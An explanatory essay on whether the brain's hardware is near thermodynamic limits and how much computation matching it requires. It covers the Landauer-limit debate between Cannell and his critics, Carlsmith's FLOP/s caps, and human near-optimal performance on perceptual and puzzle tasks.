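Cannell also thinks there is little room to improve on the brain's hardware. In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that the brain's computation uses about half a million times as much energy as the laws of physics require at its temperature. Cannell answered that the realistic minimum is far higher than the textbook one, and that the brain's energy use is within about a factor of ten of it. Both based their claims on a principle about the energy needed to erase information.

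### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always produces heat. A simple model of a one-bit memory is a box with two compartments and a single particle, which sits on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. Erasing the bit means getting the particle to the left, wherever it started, which reduces two possible states to one.

An essay in Inference derives the heat from this loss of possible states. A system that could be in any of W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Going from two states to one lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, which at temperature T takes heat of at least

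E = kT ln 2.

The brain sheds its heat into blood and bone at about 310 kelvin, so the minimum is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. On 20 watts, the brain can therefore erase no more than

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

The events that neuroscientists can observe use far more energy than this. The synapse figures below come from dividing the brain's entire 20 watts among the 10^13 to 10^15 spikes that reach synapses each second. The figure for a whole spike uses Lennie's estimate of 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules.

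| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at Landauer's limit | 3 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| Breaking down one molecule of ATP | 10^-19 | 36 |
| One spike through a synapse | 2 × 10^-14 to 2 × 10^-12 | 7 × 10^6 to 7 × 10^8 |
| One FLOP on a V100 | 3 × 10^-12 | 10^9 |
| One spike of a cortical neuron, with all its effects | 3 × 10^-10 | 9 × 10^10 |

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy cites rough estimates that around 40 per cent of the brain's energy goes on upkeep instead of signalling, but excluding that energy would hardly change the comparison. Laughlin and colleagues reached a similar result in 1998 from measurements of blowfly eyes, where synapses and cells used 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy for each bit of information.

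On these figures, Yudkowsky if anything overestimated the brain's efficiency. But the comparison treats a spike through a synapse as erasing only one bit. If a synapse performs the equivalent of a multiplication, a fair estimate of its minimum energy is higher.

### Cannell's limit for ordinary computers

Cannell argues that kT ln 2 is the energy needed for an erasure that takes unlimited time or succeeds only half the time. A useful computer has to be reliable, send its results somewhere and handle numbers of more than one bit, and he works out the energy each of these requires.

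Cannell begins with the reliability of stored bits. A bit keeps its value because an energy barrier separates 0 from 1, but random thermal motion occasionally pushes it over. The probability of this error is about e^(-E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. At room temperature, the error rate is about 2 per cent for a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (eV) and about 2 in 10^17 for a barrier of 1 eV. One eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, or roughly 50 times Landauer's minimum. He assumes that an ordinary computer loses all of this energy as heat every time it switches a bit.

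For wiring, he divides a wire into "tiles" about a nanometre long, roughly the size of a molecule, and assumes that passing a bit from one tile to the next takes as much energy as switching it. Reliable signalling then costs about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre. Cannell puts the total length of the brain's axons and dendrites at 10^9 metres, or 10^18 nanometres, and the average traffic at 10 bits per second:

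10^18 nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10^-19 joules = 1 watt.

At the brain's low voltages, with more errors, he gets about 0.1 watts.

His estimate for synapses depends on how precisely they compute. A synapse represents a quantity by the number of ions that cross a membrane. If N ions cross on average, the number varies randomly by about √N, so the synapse can signal only about √N distinguishable levels. A precision of b bits requires 2^b levels, and therefore about 2^(2b) ions. For 8 bits that is 65,536 ions, and at 0.1 eV per ion, one multiplication takes about 10^-15 joules. At 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second, the brain's synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

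Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 watts, so these minimums place it within about a factor of ten of the limit, or somewhat further from it on the lowest figures. As support, he cites physiologists' estimates that about 10^5 ions cross the membrane at a typical synapse. He also points out that most experimental analog chips use about 10^-14 joules for a multiplication at less than 8 bits, so engineers trying to save energy have not beaten his figure.

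### Slow and large for a reason

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, roughly a million times slower than a chip's clock. Cannell thinks this slowness saves energy. If each operation takes a fixed amount of energy, a brain running a thousand times faster would use 10 kilowatts instead of 10 watts. With power fixed, a faster machine has to have a smaller memory, and Cannell thinks a large memory is more useful than speed to anything that learns from a lifetime of experience.

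The brain also saves energy by keeping its memory where it computes, because a synapse both stores a weight and applies it. A graphics card must fetch its weights from memory chips about 3 centimetres away. By Cannell's wiring figure, fetching 10^15 bits over that distance takes 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. Real graphics cards use less energy by applying each weight to many inputs before fetching the next, which helps only when many inputs are available at once.

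Cannell concedes that the brain is probably about ten times wider than its computation requires, and perhaps a hundred times, but he thinks heat prevents a smaller design. A brain a tenth as wide using the same power would have to lose its heat through a hundredth of the surface, and he calculates that it would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it lost heat only by radiation. A commenter on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objected that this is the wrong formula, since blood carries the brain's heat away, and that shorter wires would use less power. Cannell replied that halving the radius would quarter the surface while at best halving the heat. Axons may be another obstacle to shrinking the brain, since according to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* they may already be at or close to their physical limit.

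Cannell claims overall that the brain is near the "pareto frontier for practical 10W computers", the point at which no practical design can improve speed, size or energy use without making another of them worse. The phrase comes from a summary in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), a post in which Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered the prize for a serious review of the physics.

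### Does a reliable bit have to cost 50 times the minimum?

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputes each of these energy requirements in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). On reliability, DaemonicSigil argues that the energy holding a bit in place need not turn into heat. A machine could recover most of it and would have to lose only kT ln 2, however reliable the erasure is.

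DaemonicSigil's follow-up, *time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023), describes how this could work. The machine first lowers the barrier between the two states, then gradually raises the energy of the state it wants to empty. If it does this slowly enough, a particle in that state crosses to the other before the machine has used much energy lifting it. In the simulation, the probability that the particle ended up in the right state approached 1, using energy on the order of kT.

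Cannell objected that a barrier is made of other particles, which the machine must also move reliably, so the method only shifts the energy loss to parts that the model leaves out. DaemonicSigil answered that the barrier moves the same way in every cycle, whatever the bit's value, so moving it creates no new information to erase.

Mike Frank, a researcher on low-energy computing whose work both men cite, joined the discussion. He explained that the remarks Cannell relied on concerned conventional designs, which erase a bit by discarding the energy of its signal. More complicated procedures can get closer to kT ln 2, but they generally take longer, and most analyses ignore the energy needed to operate the controls.

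*Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) analyses erasure by controls whose sequence of changes looks the same forwards and backwards, as with the clock signals in digital computers. Under that restriction, erasure needs far more energy than Landauer's figure, and the energy needed grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The paper concludes that efficient and accurate computers will need controls without this symmetry. So reliability does take a lot of energy in the machines people build, as Cannell maintains, but this results from how they operate and not from thermodynamics alone.

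### Moving a bit

DaemonicSigil's objection on wiring is that moving information requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and a machine could recover the energy used to set the drive moving.

Byrnes agrees, and in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) he explains why chips still use so much energy on it. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably. A signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both because that is much simpler to build, and the energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage:

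(500 / 0.7)^2 ≈ 500,000.

Losses are therefore nearly a million times higher than they have to be. Byrnes lists some ways to close the gap, such as tiny voltage converters at each transistor or mechanical switches that respond to a few millivolts. He thinks several are sound in principle, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

He also rejects the model of a wire as a row of tiles that each copy a bit to the next. When the voltage at one end of a short wire on a chip rises, the voltage along the whole wire rises at almost the same time, so there is no chain of copies that uses energy at each step. A commenter traced the tile model to work by Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov, who had used it to calculate the energy needed to send one switch's output to several others in the densest possible device. For long wires, they used ordinary electrical formulas.

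Byrnes's formula for present-day chips gives about 10^-20 joules per bit per nanometre, about a tenth of Cannell's figure for reliable signalling. Byrnes considers the rough agreement a coincidence, while Cannell considers it evidence for his limit. Cannell said he regretted calling that limit fundamental, and now describes it as a trade-off between size, speed and energy. He points out that thin axons use about 1 eV per bit per nanometre, and that axons with an insulating sheath use about as little energy as copper wires on a chip, although evolution and engineering worked with completely different materials. These similarities are reasonable evidence that improvement is hard, but they can't show that it is impossible, particularly since Byrnes has identified a specific reason why chips waste energy.

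Cannell answers most of these objections by saying that he meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which include all current chips and, in his view, all brains. He accepted that he should say so more consistently. With that qualification, he and DaemonicSigil agree about most of the physics. They still disagree about whether a future machine could escape the practical limits, and nothing known about the brain can settle that.

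### How precise a synapse needs to be

Even as a claim about conventional computers, Cannell's estimate depends heavily on his choice of 8 bits. Removing one bit of precision divides the number of ions needed by four. At 5 bits, about the precision that Bartol and colleagues estimated for a synapse, a multiplication needs about 1,000 ions and 1.6 × 10^-17 joules. The minimum power for all the brain's synapses then falls to between 0.002 and 0.02 watts.

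Cannell chose 8 bits partly because artificial networks seem to need about that much precision to learn well. But learning needs that precision in the stored weight, which has to accumulate many small changes. A trained network can run at much lower precision, as Cannell notes, so a synapse could store a weight to 8 bits without transmitting every spike that accurately. He replies that synapses vary, and that the most precise ones would account for most of the energy. That would support his estimate only if a fair share of synapses are that precise.

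A commenter on the prize post raised the same issue, asking how the brain could be near any limit when each spike through a synapse involves about 10,000 transmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cell then has to pump back. Cannell answered that a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it, adjusts it and boosts the signal, and that large numbers of ions keep the noise down. This did not satisfy the commenter, because it doesn't explain why the number has to be so large. Cannell's formula does explain it, but only for a synapse that needs 7 or 8 bits.

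DaemonicSigil suggested avoiding ions, since a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could in principle take less than 0.32 eV, compared with Cannell's figure of 6,500 eV. Real circuits can't come close to 0.32 eV. The most efficient digital design that Carlsmith found erases about 512 bits in an 8-bit multiplication, which takes roughly 10 eV at Landauer's limit. Cannell adds that such a circuit has about 10^5 nanometre-sized lengths of wire. If each dissipates 0.1 eV, the wiring alone takes 10,000 eV and a digital synapse saves no energy. The dispute about multiplication therefore depends largely on how much energy wires must use.

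In 2021 the neuroscientists William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that the human cortex uses only about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts, 35 times as much, for communication, which includes spikes and the release of transmitter. The large share for communication supports Cannell's emphasis on wiring. But 0.1 watts is a tenth of the upper end of his minimum for synapses, and no device can use less than its minimum. The cortex is only part of the brain, but leaving out the rest cannot explain a tenfold gap. Either the brain performs fewer than 10^15 multiplications per second or most of them are less precise than 8 bits. Levy and Calvert also estimated that a neuron's computational efficiency is a factor of 10^8 below the best possible value, which is close to the worst of the figures from the blowfly's eye.

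### A cap on the FLOP/s the brain's tasks could need

Carlsmith used Landauer's principle for another purpose, to find a number of FLOP/s that no machine would need to exceed in order to do the brain's tasks. An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and leaves one, so it erases at least as many bits as one number contains. If the brain's operations resemble FLOPs, its energy supply limits how many it can perform:

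| Assumed cost of one FLOP | Most FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| 1 bit erased | 7 × 10^21 |
| 8 bits erased, the least for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic | 9 × 10^20 |
| 1 molecule of ATP | 1 to 2 × 10^20 |
| 10 molecules of ATP | 1 to 2 × 10^19 |
| 512 bits erased, as in an efficient digital multiplier | 10^19 |
| 10^-15 joules, Cannell's figure for an 8-bit analog multiplication | 2 × 10^16 |

The argument's weakness is that the brain may not do anything like a FLOP. Carlsmith illustrates this by extending his bridge analogy. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of an old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. If the bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another. But if it is steel, we can infer very little from the mortar, because steel may need hardly any.

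Some computations don't require erasing any information. Multiplying two primes and factoring the product are both one-to-one, apart from the order of the primes, so neither has to lose information. Yet the factoring can take an enormous number of FLOPs. More generally, a computer can avoid erasing bits by using only steps that it can run backwards. A machine that adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the total, 81, has lost information. If it also keeps the 58, it can recover the 23, so it has erased nothing. A computer that uses only such steps, called a reversible computer, saves its intermediate results and later runs the calculation backwards to clear them.

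Christiano told Open Philanthropy that the extra steps are not a serious obstacle, and that the difficulty is building the hardware. A reversible machine can't spend energy to force its parts into a known state, so it has to work correctly from whatever state they are in. He gave the example of proteins that could directly multiply by large matrices. Landauer's principle would require the multiplications to be reversible, but reversible ones are just as useful for deep learning. The principle alone therefore can't rule out a brain that computes this way.

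In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, said that most statistical physicists pay little attention to reversible computing because they regard it as a non-starter.

Carlsmith needs two assumptions to get a cap despite this loophole. The first is that the brain's smallest useful operation erases at least one bit, or uses at least as much energy as erasing one. The second is that a single FLOP is enough to reproduce whatever matters about that operation. Most of the experts he consulted on this point found both plausible. The physicist Jess Riedel observed that perception has to discard a huge amount of information. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to extract an answer as simple as whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right.

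A stronger reason to accept the cap is that brains are warm, have large parts, and rely on diffusion, which is irreversible. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel mentioned biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits, and called it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes near Landauer's limit. The brain could exceed the cap only through undetected reversible computation that uses millions of times less energy than the processes around it.

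Christiano bases his version of the cap on the number of ATP molecules the brain uses, which Carlsmith estimated at no more than about 10^20 per second. Christiano would be extremely surprised if the brain got more useful computation from one molecule than engineers get from one FLOP, so he is very confident that 10^20 FLOP/s is enough. He is also very willing to bet that the brain needs at least ten molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would lower the cap to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

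Caps this high don't settle most of the disagreement about how much the brain computes. The physicist Jared Kaplan, in notes published by Open Philanthropy, compared the method to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. He still thought it a useful answer to people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes. The highest estimate from single neurons, based on a seven-layer network that imitates a cortical cell, implies 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, or at least ten FLOPs for every molecule of ATP. If Christiano's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is right, most of that arithmetic can't correspond to useful work in the neuron. The estimates from the smaller ELM networks, at 2 × 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s, are below his cap.

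Cannell goes much further and argues that physical limits rule out rates far above 10^15 operations per second. That conclusion depends on his assumption about precision, because at 5 bits his method would allow about 10^18 operations per second on 20 watts.

### Efficient hardware and wasteful algorithms

These physical limits concern the energy per operation, not the number of operations. Cannell could be right about the brain's hardware even if a good program could do the brain's tasks with a millionth of the operations. Conversely, the brain could use a hundred million times the minimum energy per operation without performing any unnecessary operations.

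Physical limits do affect B, the computing power of the brain itself. If B can't be much more than 10^15 FLOP/s, neither can the minimum needed to match the brain. A lower B also proportionally lowers any floor based on Christiano's claim about near-optimal tasks. Evidence about energy can therefore lower a high estimate of the minimum, but it can't raise a low one.

Cannell argues that if the brain's hardware is near its limit, its learning algorithms probably are too, because the same evolutionary process produced both over the same period. He calls this part of his case "softer and less quantitative". A commenter replied that people's intellectual abilities differ far more than their brains' energy use, which suggests that the brain's algorithms could be much improved. Cannell attributed the differences in ability to small variations in hardware, compounded by different experience.

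His most specific evidence about algorithms is that people recognise complex scenes in only a dozen to a hundred sequential steps, which may well be close to the fewest possible. But the sorting examples showed that taking few steps is no evidence that an algorithm uses few operations.

Wolpert thought the brain uses so much energy that we should presume it is highly optimised to save it. How far the pressure to save energy reduces the number of operations depends on what the brain uses energy for, which seems to be mostly sending signals. Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin explain in *Why a Bigger Brain?* that an axon's diameter grows in proportion to its firing rate, so doubling the rate quadruples both its volume and its energy supply. They use this to derive the rules that a brain should send only what it needs to, at the lowest acceptable rate, over as little wire as possible.

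A brain that follows those rules may perform more operations than necessary. By Levy and Calvert's figures, the cortex uses 3.6 watts for communication and computation together. Halving its communication would save nearly half of that power, while halving its computation without changing the signals it sends would save less than 2 per cent. Natural selection would therefore favour a circuit that did a good deal of extra local computation to avoid sending a few spikes, even though a program that minimised FLOPs would omit that computation.

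## How close people come to the best possible performance

The claim that the brain is near-optimal on some task needs evidence about performance, because measurements of energy use can't establish how good the brain's methods are. Since the 1940s, researchers have compared people's performance on sensory tasks with the best that the available information allows, and on a few tasks people come very close. Christiano's claim also requires that the brain's method use few operations and that the task occupy a substantial portion of the brain.

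### The ideal observer

The best possible performance is that of the ideal observer, a calculation that makes the fewest errors possible with the information in the stimulus. In the object-recognition task in *Human efficiency for recognizing 3D objects in luminance noise* (Tjan, Braje and colleagues, 1995), the ideal observer is given every view of every object that might appear, and it picks the object most likely to have produced the noisy picture. It still makes some mistakes, because noise can make one object look more like another.

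Suppose a faint disk appears in one of two noisy pictures and someone has to choose which. Their sensitivity, written d′, is the gap between the average evidence for the two answers, divided by the typical random variation in that evidence. Someone with no bias towards either answer is right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, define efficiency as

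efficiency = (person's d′ / ideal observer's d′)^2.

If the ideal observer is right 84 per cent of the time, its d′ is 1.99. A person who is right 76 per cent of the time has a d′ of 1.41, and an efficiency of (1.41/1.99)^2, or about 50 per cent. Squaring the ratio converts it to a share of the information, because doubling the number of independent readings multiplies d′ by only √2. The ideal observer would therefore need only about half the evidence to do as well as this person.

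People lose efficiency in two ways, which Legge (1989) attributes to work by Burgess and Barlow. They may ignore some of the information, or use all of it but add random errors, called internal noise. If someone uses all the information and their internal noise is r times as large as the noise in the picture, their efficiency is 1/(1 + r^2). Murray and colleagues put the usual range of r at about 0 to 2, which corresponds to efficiencies of 100 down to 20 per cent.

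The highest efficiencies therefore come from experiments in which the picture itself is very noisy. According to *Contrast discrimination in noise* (Legge, 1987), the viewer's internal noise matters much more on plain backgrounds, where even the best human contrast sensitivity falls far short of the ideal.

### Single photons

Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne published the classic experiment on the limits of vision in 1942. People sat in the dark until their eyes had adapted, then reported whether they saw very brief, dim flashes. The number of photons (particles of light) that the eye absorbs from such a flash varies by chance, so how sharply detection improves with brightness depends on how many photons a person needs. Doubling the brightness of a flash that people see half the time should raise that rate to 75 per cent if one photon is enough, and to about 97 per cent if they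 need six. In the experiment, detection improved sharply enough to imply a threshold of roughly five to seven photons.

Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, used a light source that could send one photon at a time. In each trial, one of two brief intervals might contain a photon, and the participant chose which. Three young men completed 30,767 trials, of which 2,420 passed the checks for a single photon. The participants were right in 51.6 ± 1.0 per cent of those, and in 60 per cent of the ones in which they felt most confident.

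A result this close to chance can still be near the best possible. Tinsley and colleagues estimate that only about 6 per cent of the photons produced a signal in the retina. An observer who detected every such signal, had no false alarms and guessed on the other trials would be right 53 per cent of the time. The overall result lies between chance and 53 per cent, but is too imprecise to rule out either. The trials in which people were highly confident are better evidence that they detected something. Tinsley and colleagues argue that losses in the eye and false signals in its light-sensitive cells can explain the performance without further losses in the brain.

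*Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways*, however, reports estimates of the human threshold that range from a few absorbed photons to several tens. It also describes a retinal pathway that removes almost all responses to single photons. If people rely on that pathway near the threshold, they discard real signals along with the noise.

The ideal calculation is tiny. Hecht's flash fell on about 500 rods, the cells that respond to dim light, so a program could add up their signals with about 500 additions and compare the total with a threshold. Even adding up the signals from all of the roughly 10^8 rods in an eye, once per interval, would take only about 10^8 FLOP/s in an experiment like Tinsley's. The retina also does much of the adding before any signal leaves the eye. Vision may be close to a physical limit in this task, but the task uses little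 of the brain and doesn't give a useful lower bound on the computing power needed to match it.

### Patterns in noise

The highest efficiency that Murray and colleagues cite is 83 per cent, with a standard error of 15, from an experiment by Burgess, Wagner, Jennings and Barlow in which people had to detect a small increase in contrast. People were right 69 per cent of the time, so by the formula above the ideal observer would have been right about 71 per cent. In a harder task, detecting symmetry, Barlow found an efficiency of 50 per cent when people were right 60 per cent of the time and the ideal observer would have been right about 64 per cent.

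Most tasks have given lower figures. *Influence of Correspondence Noise and Spatial Scaling on the Upper Limit* cites about 30 per cent for detecting dots that move together, and *Seeing and Hearing a Word* gives 20 per cent for detecting a brief, regular ripple, whether seen or heard. Tjan and colleagues found only 3 to 8 per cent for recognising simple solid shapes, probably the closest of these tasks to everyday seeing.

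| Task | Human efficiency | Main work in the ideal calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a small increase in contrast | 83% | One weighted sum of the pixels |
| Detect symmetry among dots | 50% | Compare pairs of dots |
| Detect dots moving together | about 30% | Match dots between successive pictures |
| Recognise one of four solid shapes | 3–8% | Compare the picture with every stored view |

None of these calculations needs much computing power. When the pattern and the statistics of the noise are known, the ideal observer can multiply each pixel by a fixed weight, add the results and compare the total with a threshold, as *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* explains. Murray and colleagues' experiment used pictures of 31 by 31 pixels. Each trial showed two pictures for half a second each, one second apart, and people had to decide whether a white spot or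 a black one came first. Computing a weighted sum for both pictures takes fewer than 4,000 FLOP, or about 2,000 FLOP/s over the two-second trial.

If a person's brain can perform 10^15 FLOP/s and they used a tenth of it for those two seconds, they would use 2 × 10^14 FLOP, about 50 billion times as much as the program. If they used only a millionth of it, they would still use about 500,000 times as much. A person can therefore use nearly all the information in a picture while their brain performs far more operations than the task needs.

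*The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* (Neri, 2018) reports an experiment in which, in the basic version, people saw two rows of 13 vertical bars for a twentieth of a second and had to say which row had the brighter middle bar. The brightness of every bar varied at random, and markers showed where the middle was. Since the other 12 bars in each row were irrelevant, the best possible method is to compare only the two middle bars. From 614,050 trials across all versions of the task, Neri concluded that the small circuits that could explain people's answers are not even approximately optimal.

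These tasks are narrow, while a person's visual system has to be ready for anything, and the ideal calculation grows when it has more possibilities to consider. For the four solid shapes, each in eight views, it compares the picture with 32 stored ones, which takes about 4 million FLOP with 65,536 pixels. With 100,000 objects in 1,000 views each, the same method would take about 10^13 FLOP for one glance. That is a substantial amount, but this is only the most obvious method, and a better program could do less work by rejecting most objects after looking at a few features. On the one task in the table that resembles this, people use less than a tenth of the information, so a program that only had to match them could be much less thorough.

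### Combining senses, and losing information

In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge they could both see and feel. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by its reliability, which is 1 divided by the square of its typical error. If sight has a typical error of 1 millimetre and touch has one of 2 millimetres, sight should get four-fifths of the weight and touch one-fifth. The combined estimate has a typical error of about 0.9 millimetres, smaller than that of either sense alone. When Ernst and Banks made the picture noisier, people relied more on touch, and both their weights and their accuracy came close to the predictions.

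Later results have been mixed. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* lists eight studies in which people gave too much weight to one sense. It also lists failures in other tasks, including a fairly simple one in which humans and monkeys sorted pictures suboptimally. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed the wider literature in 2018 and found suboptimal decisions in many kinds of perceptual tasks. They recommended that researchers focus less on whether people are optimal and more on modeling what they do.

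Many classic experiments offer only two choices, which may make people seem closer to the best possible performance than they are. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, ran four experiments with more choices and concluded that most of the information in the brain's sensory signals never reaches the stage at which people decide.

Neither set of results shows how many operations the brain uses. Once the weights are known, Ernst and Banks's ideal combination takes two multiplications and an addition, so people's success at it isn't evidence of an efficient algorithm. Falling short of the ideal isn't evidence of a wasteful algorithm either, because discarding information can save operations. If a brain weighing six possible answers passes on only the most likely one, later stages handle one value instead of six. A brain under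 pressure to save operations might well make the errors that Rahnev and Denison collected.

### How much of the brain these tasks use

Christiano's second condition is also a problem for the sensory experiments, because a small spot on a screen doesn't fully engage the visual cortex. The first visual area alone has about 10,000 modules, each with around 100,000 neurons and each responsible for a small patch of the scene, and the spot falls within only a few of those patches. A task that fully engaged the visual cortex might count as using a substantial portion of the brain, since it makes up about 27 per cent of the human cortex (Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*).

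Some visual decisions may depend on even fewer cells. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites recordings in which a single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex distinguished two stimuli as precisely as the whole animal did. This suggests that an animal can do a simple task very well while most of its brain is free for other work. But that neuron depends on many others for its input, so the finding doesn't prove that the rest are unnecessary.

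### Puzzles that are hard for computers

Puzzles of known computational difficulty test the brain's methods more directly, because the obstacle is the amount of searching rather than noise. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of points. When people can see the points on a map, their routes are typically no more than about 10 per cent longer than the shortest. In 2006, Matthew Dry and colleagues tested people on puzzles with 10 to 120 points and found that the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the number of points.

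People can avoid the exponential time that the best known exact methods take because they don't have to find the exact shortest route. For points on a flat map, a program can provably get within any fixed percentage of the shortest route in time that grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The human timings may also reflect the work of drawing the route, which has one link per point regardless of how the person chooses the links.

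Ordinary computer methods can do about as well as people. People clearly do better than the method of always going to the nearest unvisited point, which gives routes about 25 per cent too long. Another standard method, 2-opt, starts with any route and repeatedly replaces two links with two shorter ones. Its routes are typically about 5 per cent longer than the shortest. With 100 points there are about 5,000 pairs of links to check, so checking them all 100 times, at four operations each, takes 2 million FLOP. If a person's brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and a tenth of it works on the puzzle for two minutes, it uses about 10^16 FLOP. Even if a program needed 10^10 FLOP to find the points in a picture, the person would use about a million times as much.

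Human limitations are more obvious in the knapsack problem, in which people have to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. A common shortcut is to keep adding whichever item has the most value per kilogram. For example, the limit might be 10 kilograms, with one 6-kilogram item worth 9 and two 5-kilogram items worth 7 each. Someone using the shortcut packs the 6-kilogram item first, after which nothing else fits, for a total of 9. The best choice is the two 5-kilogram items, worth 14 together. Someone who starts with one of those can reach the best answer by following the shortcut from there. One measure of a puzzle's difficulty is how many items must be packed before the shortcut leads to the best answer.

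Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, found that people did worse on puzzles that are computationally harder. Their attempts resembled computer algorithms in some ways, but were hindered by limited memory. Only a minority of participants found the best solution, and those who did seemed not to realise it. According to *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, each puzzle had 10 to 12 items, and participants almost never used the full five minutes allowed. The computer added up the items' values and weights for them.

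Twelve items make 4,096 possible sets. A program that moves from one set to the next by adding or removing a single item needs about four operations per set, or about 16,000 to check them all. Spread over five minutes, that is fewer than 60 operations per second. Most people did not find the best answer, even though their brains were using perhaps a trillion times as much computing power, so the brain is far from the algorithmic limit on this task.

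Juan Pablo Franco, Bossaerts, Murawski and colleagues extended this work in 2022 to yes-or-no versions of the knapsack, travelling salesman and satisfiability puzzles. In satisfiability, a formula with few rules is usually easy because many settings work, and one with very many rules is usually easy because a contradiction turns up quickly. The hardest cases tend to lie in between. The researchers found that measures of hardness based on such structure predicted both how long people took and how often they were right on all three puzzles.

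So people have no general trick that avoids the difficulty computers face. But this pattern is weak evidence about efficiency, because two solvers running the same search would find the same puzzles hardest even if one used a billion times as many operations per step. The experiments show how effort grows with difficulty, whereas Christiano's claim is about the total number of operations.

Brain scans don't yet fill this gap. In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, 20 volunteers in a scanner decided whether any set of items could reach a target value within a weight limit. Such scans can show which regions change their activity as the puzzles get harder, but not how many useful operations the brain performs, and an active region may not be necessary for solving the puzzle.

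### Ten bits per second

However much work goes on inside the brain, remarkably little information seems to come out. Zheng and Meister estimate that people act on the world at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a fast typist, who types two words a second. At five characters per word and about one bit per character, since English is so predictable, that comes to

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

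Zheng and Meister found similar rates in many other activities. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one champion memorised a cube's arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, which is 12 bits per second. The 2018 record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards equates to 18 bits per second. Some language tasks are faster. Published estimates are 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading, though they think the true rate for speech is lower. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* estimates the capacity of deliberate mental control at only 3 to 4 bits per second.

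The senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister estimate that the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and the optic nerve up to about 100 million. Behaviour therefore uses about one in every hundred million bits the senses can supply. Zheng and Meister call this perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

The brain may still need a lot of computing power, because a short answer can take a great deal of computation to find, as with the factoring of RSA-240. The input rate gives only a low minimum. Reading the optic nerve's 100 million bits per second as 8-bit numbers takes about 10^7 operations per second, roughly the same as the earlier figure based on Moravec's count of the nerve's signals.

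Zheng and Meister have a better argument that deliberate thought needs few neurons. A simulated circuit of 2,000 simple neurons reproduces many features of how monkeys make perceptual decisions. At the rate given earlier for Izhikevich's neuron model, computing when those neurons fire would take about 3 × 10^7 FLOP/s. A fruit fly flies, navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons, which would take under 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s at the same rate. The human prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 fly brains. Zheng and Meister don't know why it needs so many.

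They reject the explanation that neurons are too noisy or that the brain keeps many copies of the same cell. A single neuron can transmit about 2 bits per spike, and in the primate retina just one cell of each type covers any given point. This conflicts with the redundancy that Meister had earlier described to Carlsmith, and it weakens the case for lowering brain-based estimates to account for noise or redundancy, at least for the retina. There is much less evidence about the regions involved in thinking.

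Laboratory tasks may instead be too simple to reveal what the neurons are for. Making a cup of tea involves 45 brief subtasks, and Zheng and Meister suggest that billions of neurons might be needed to route information as people switch between subtasks. They propose recording from the brain during a rapid series of different tasks. If they are right about routing, a circuit that makes a single decision is a poor guide to what a whole day's behaviour requires.

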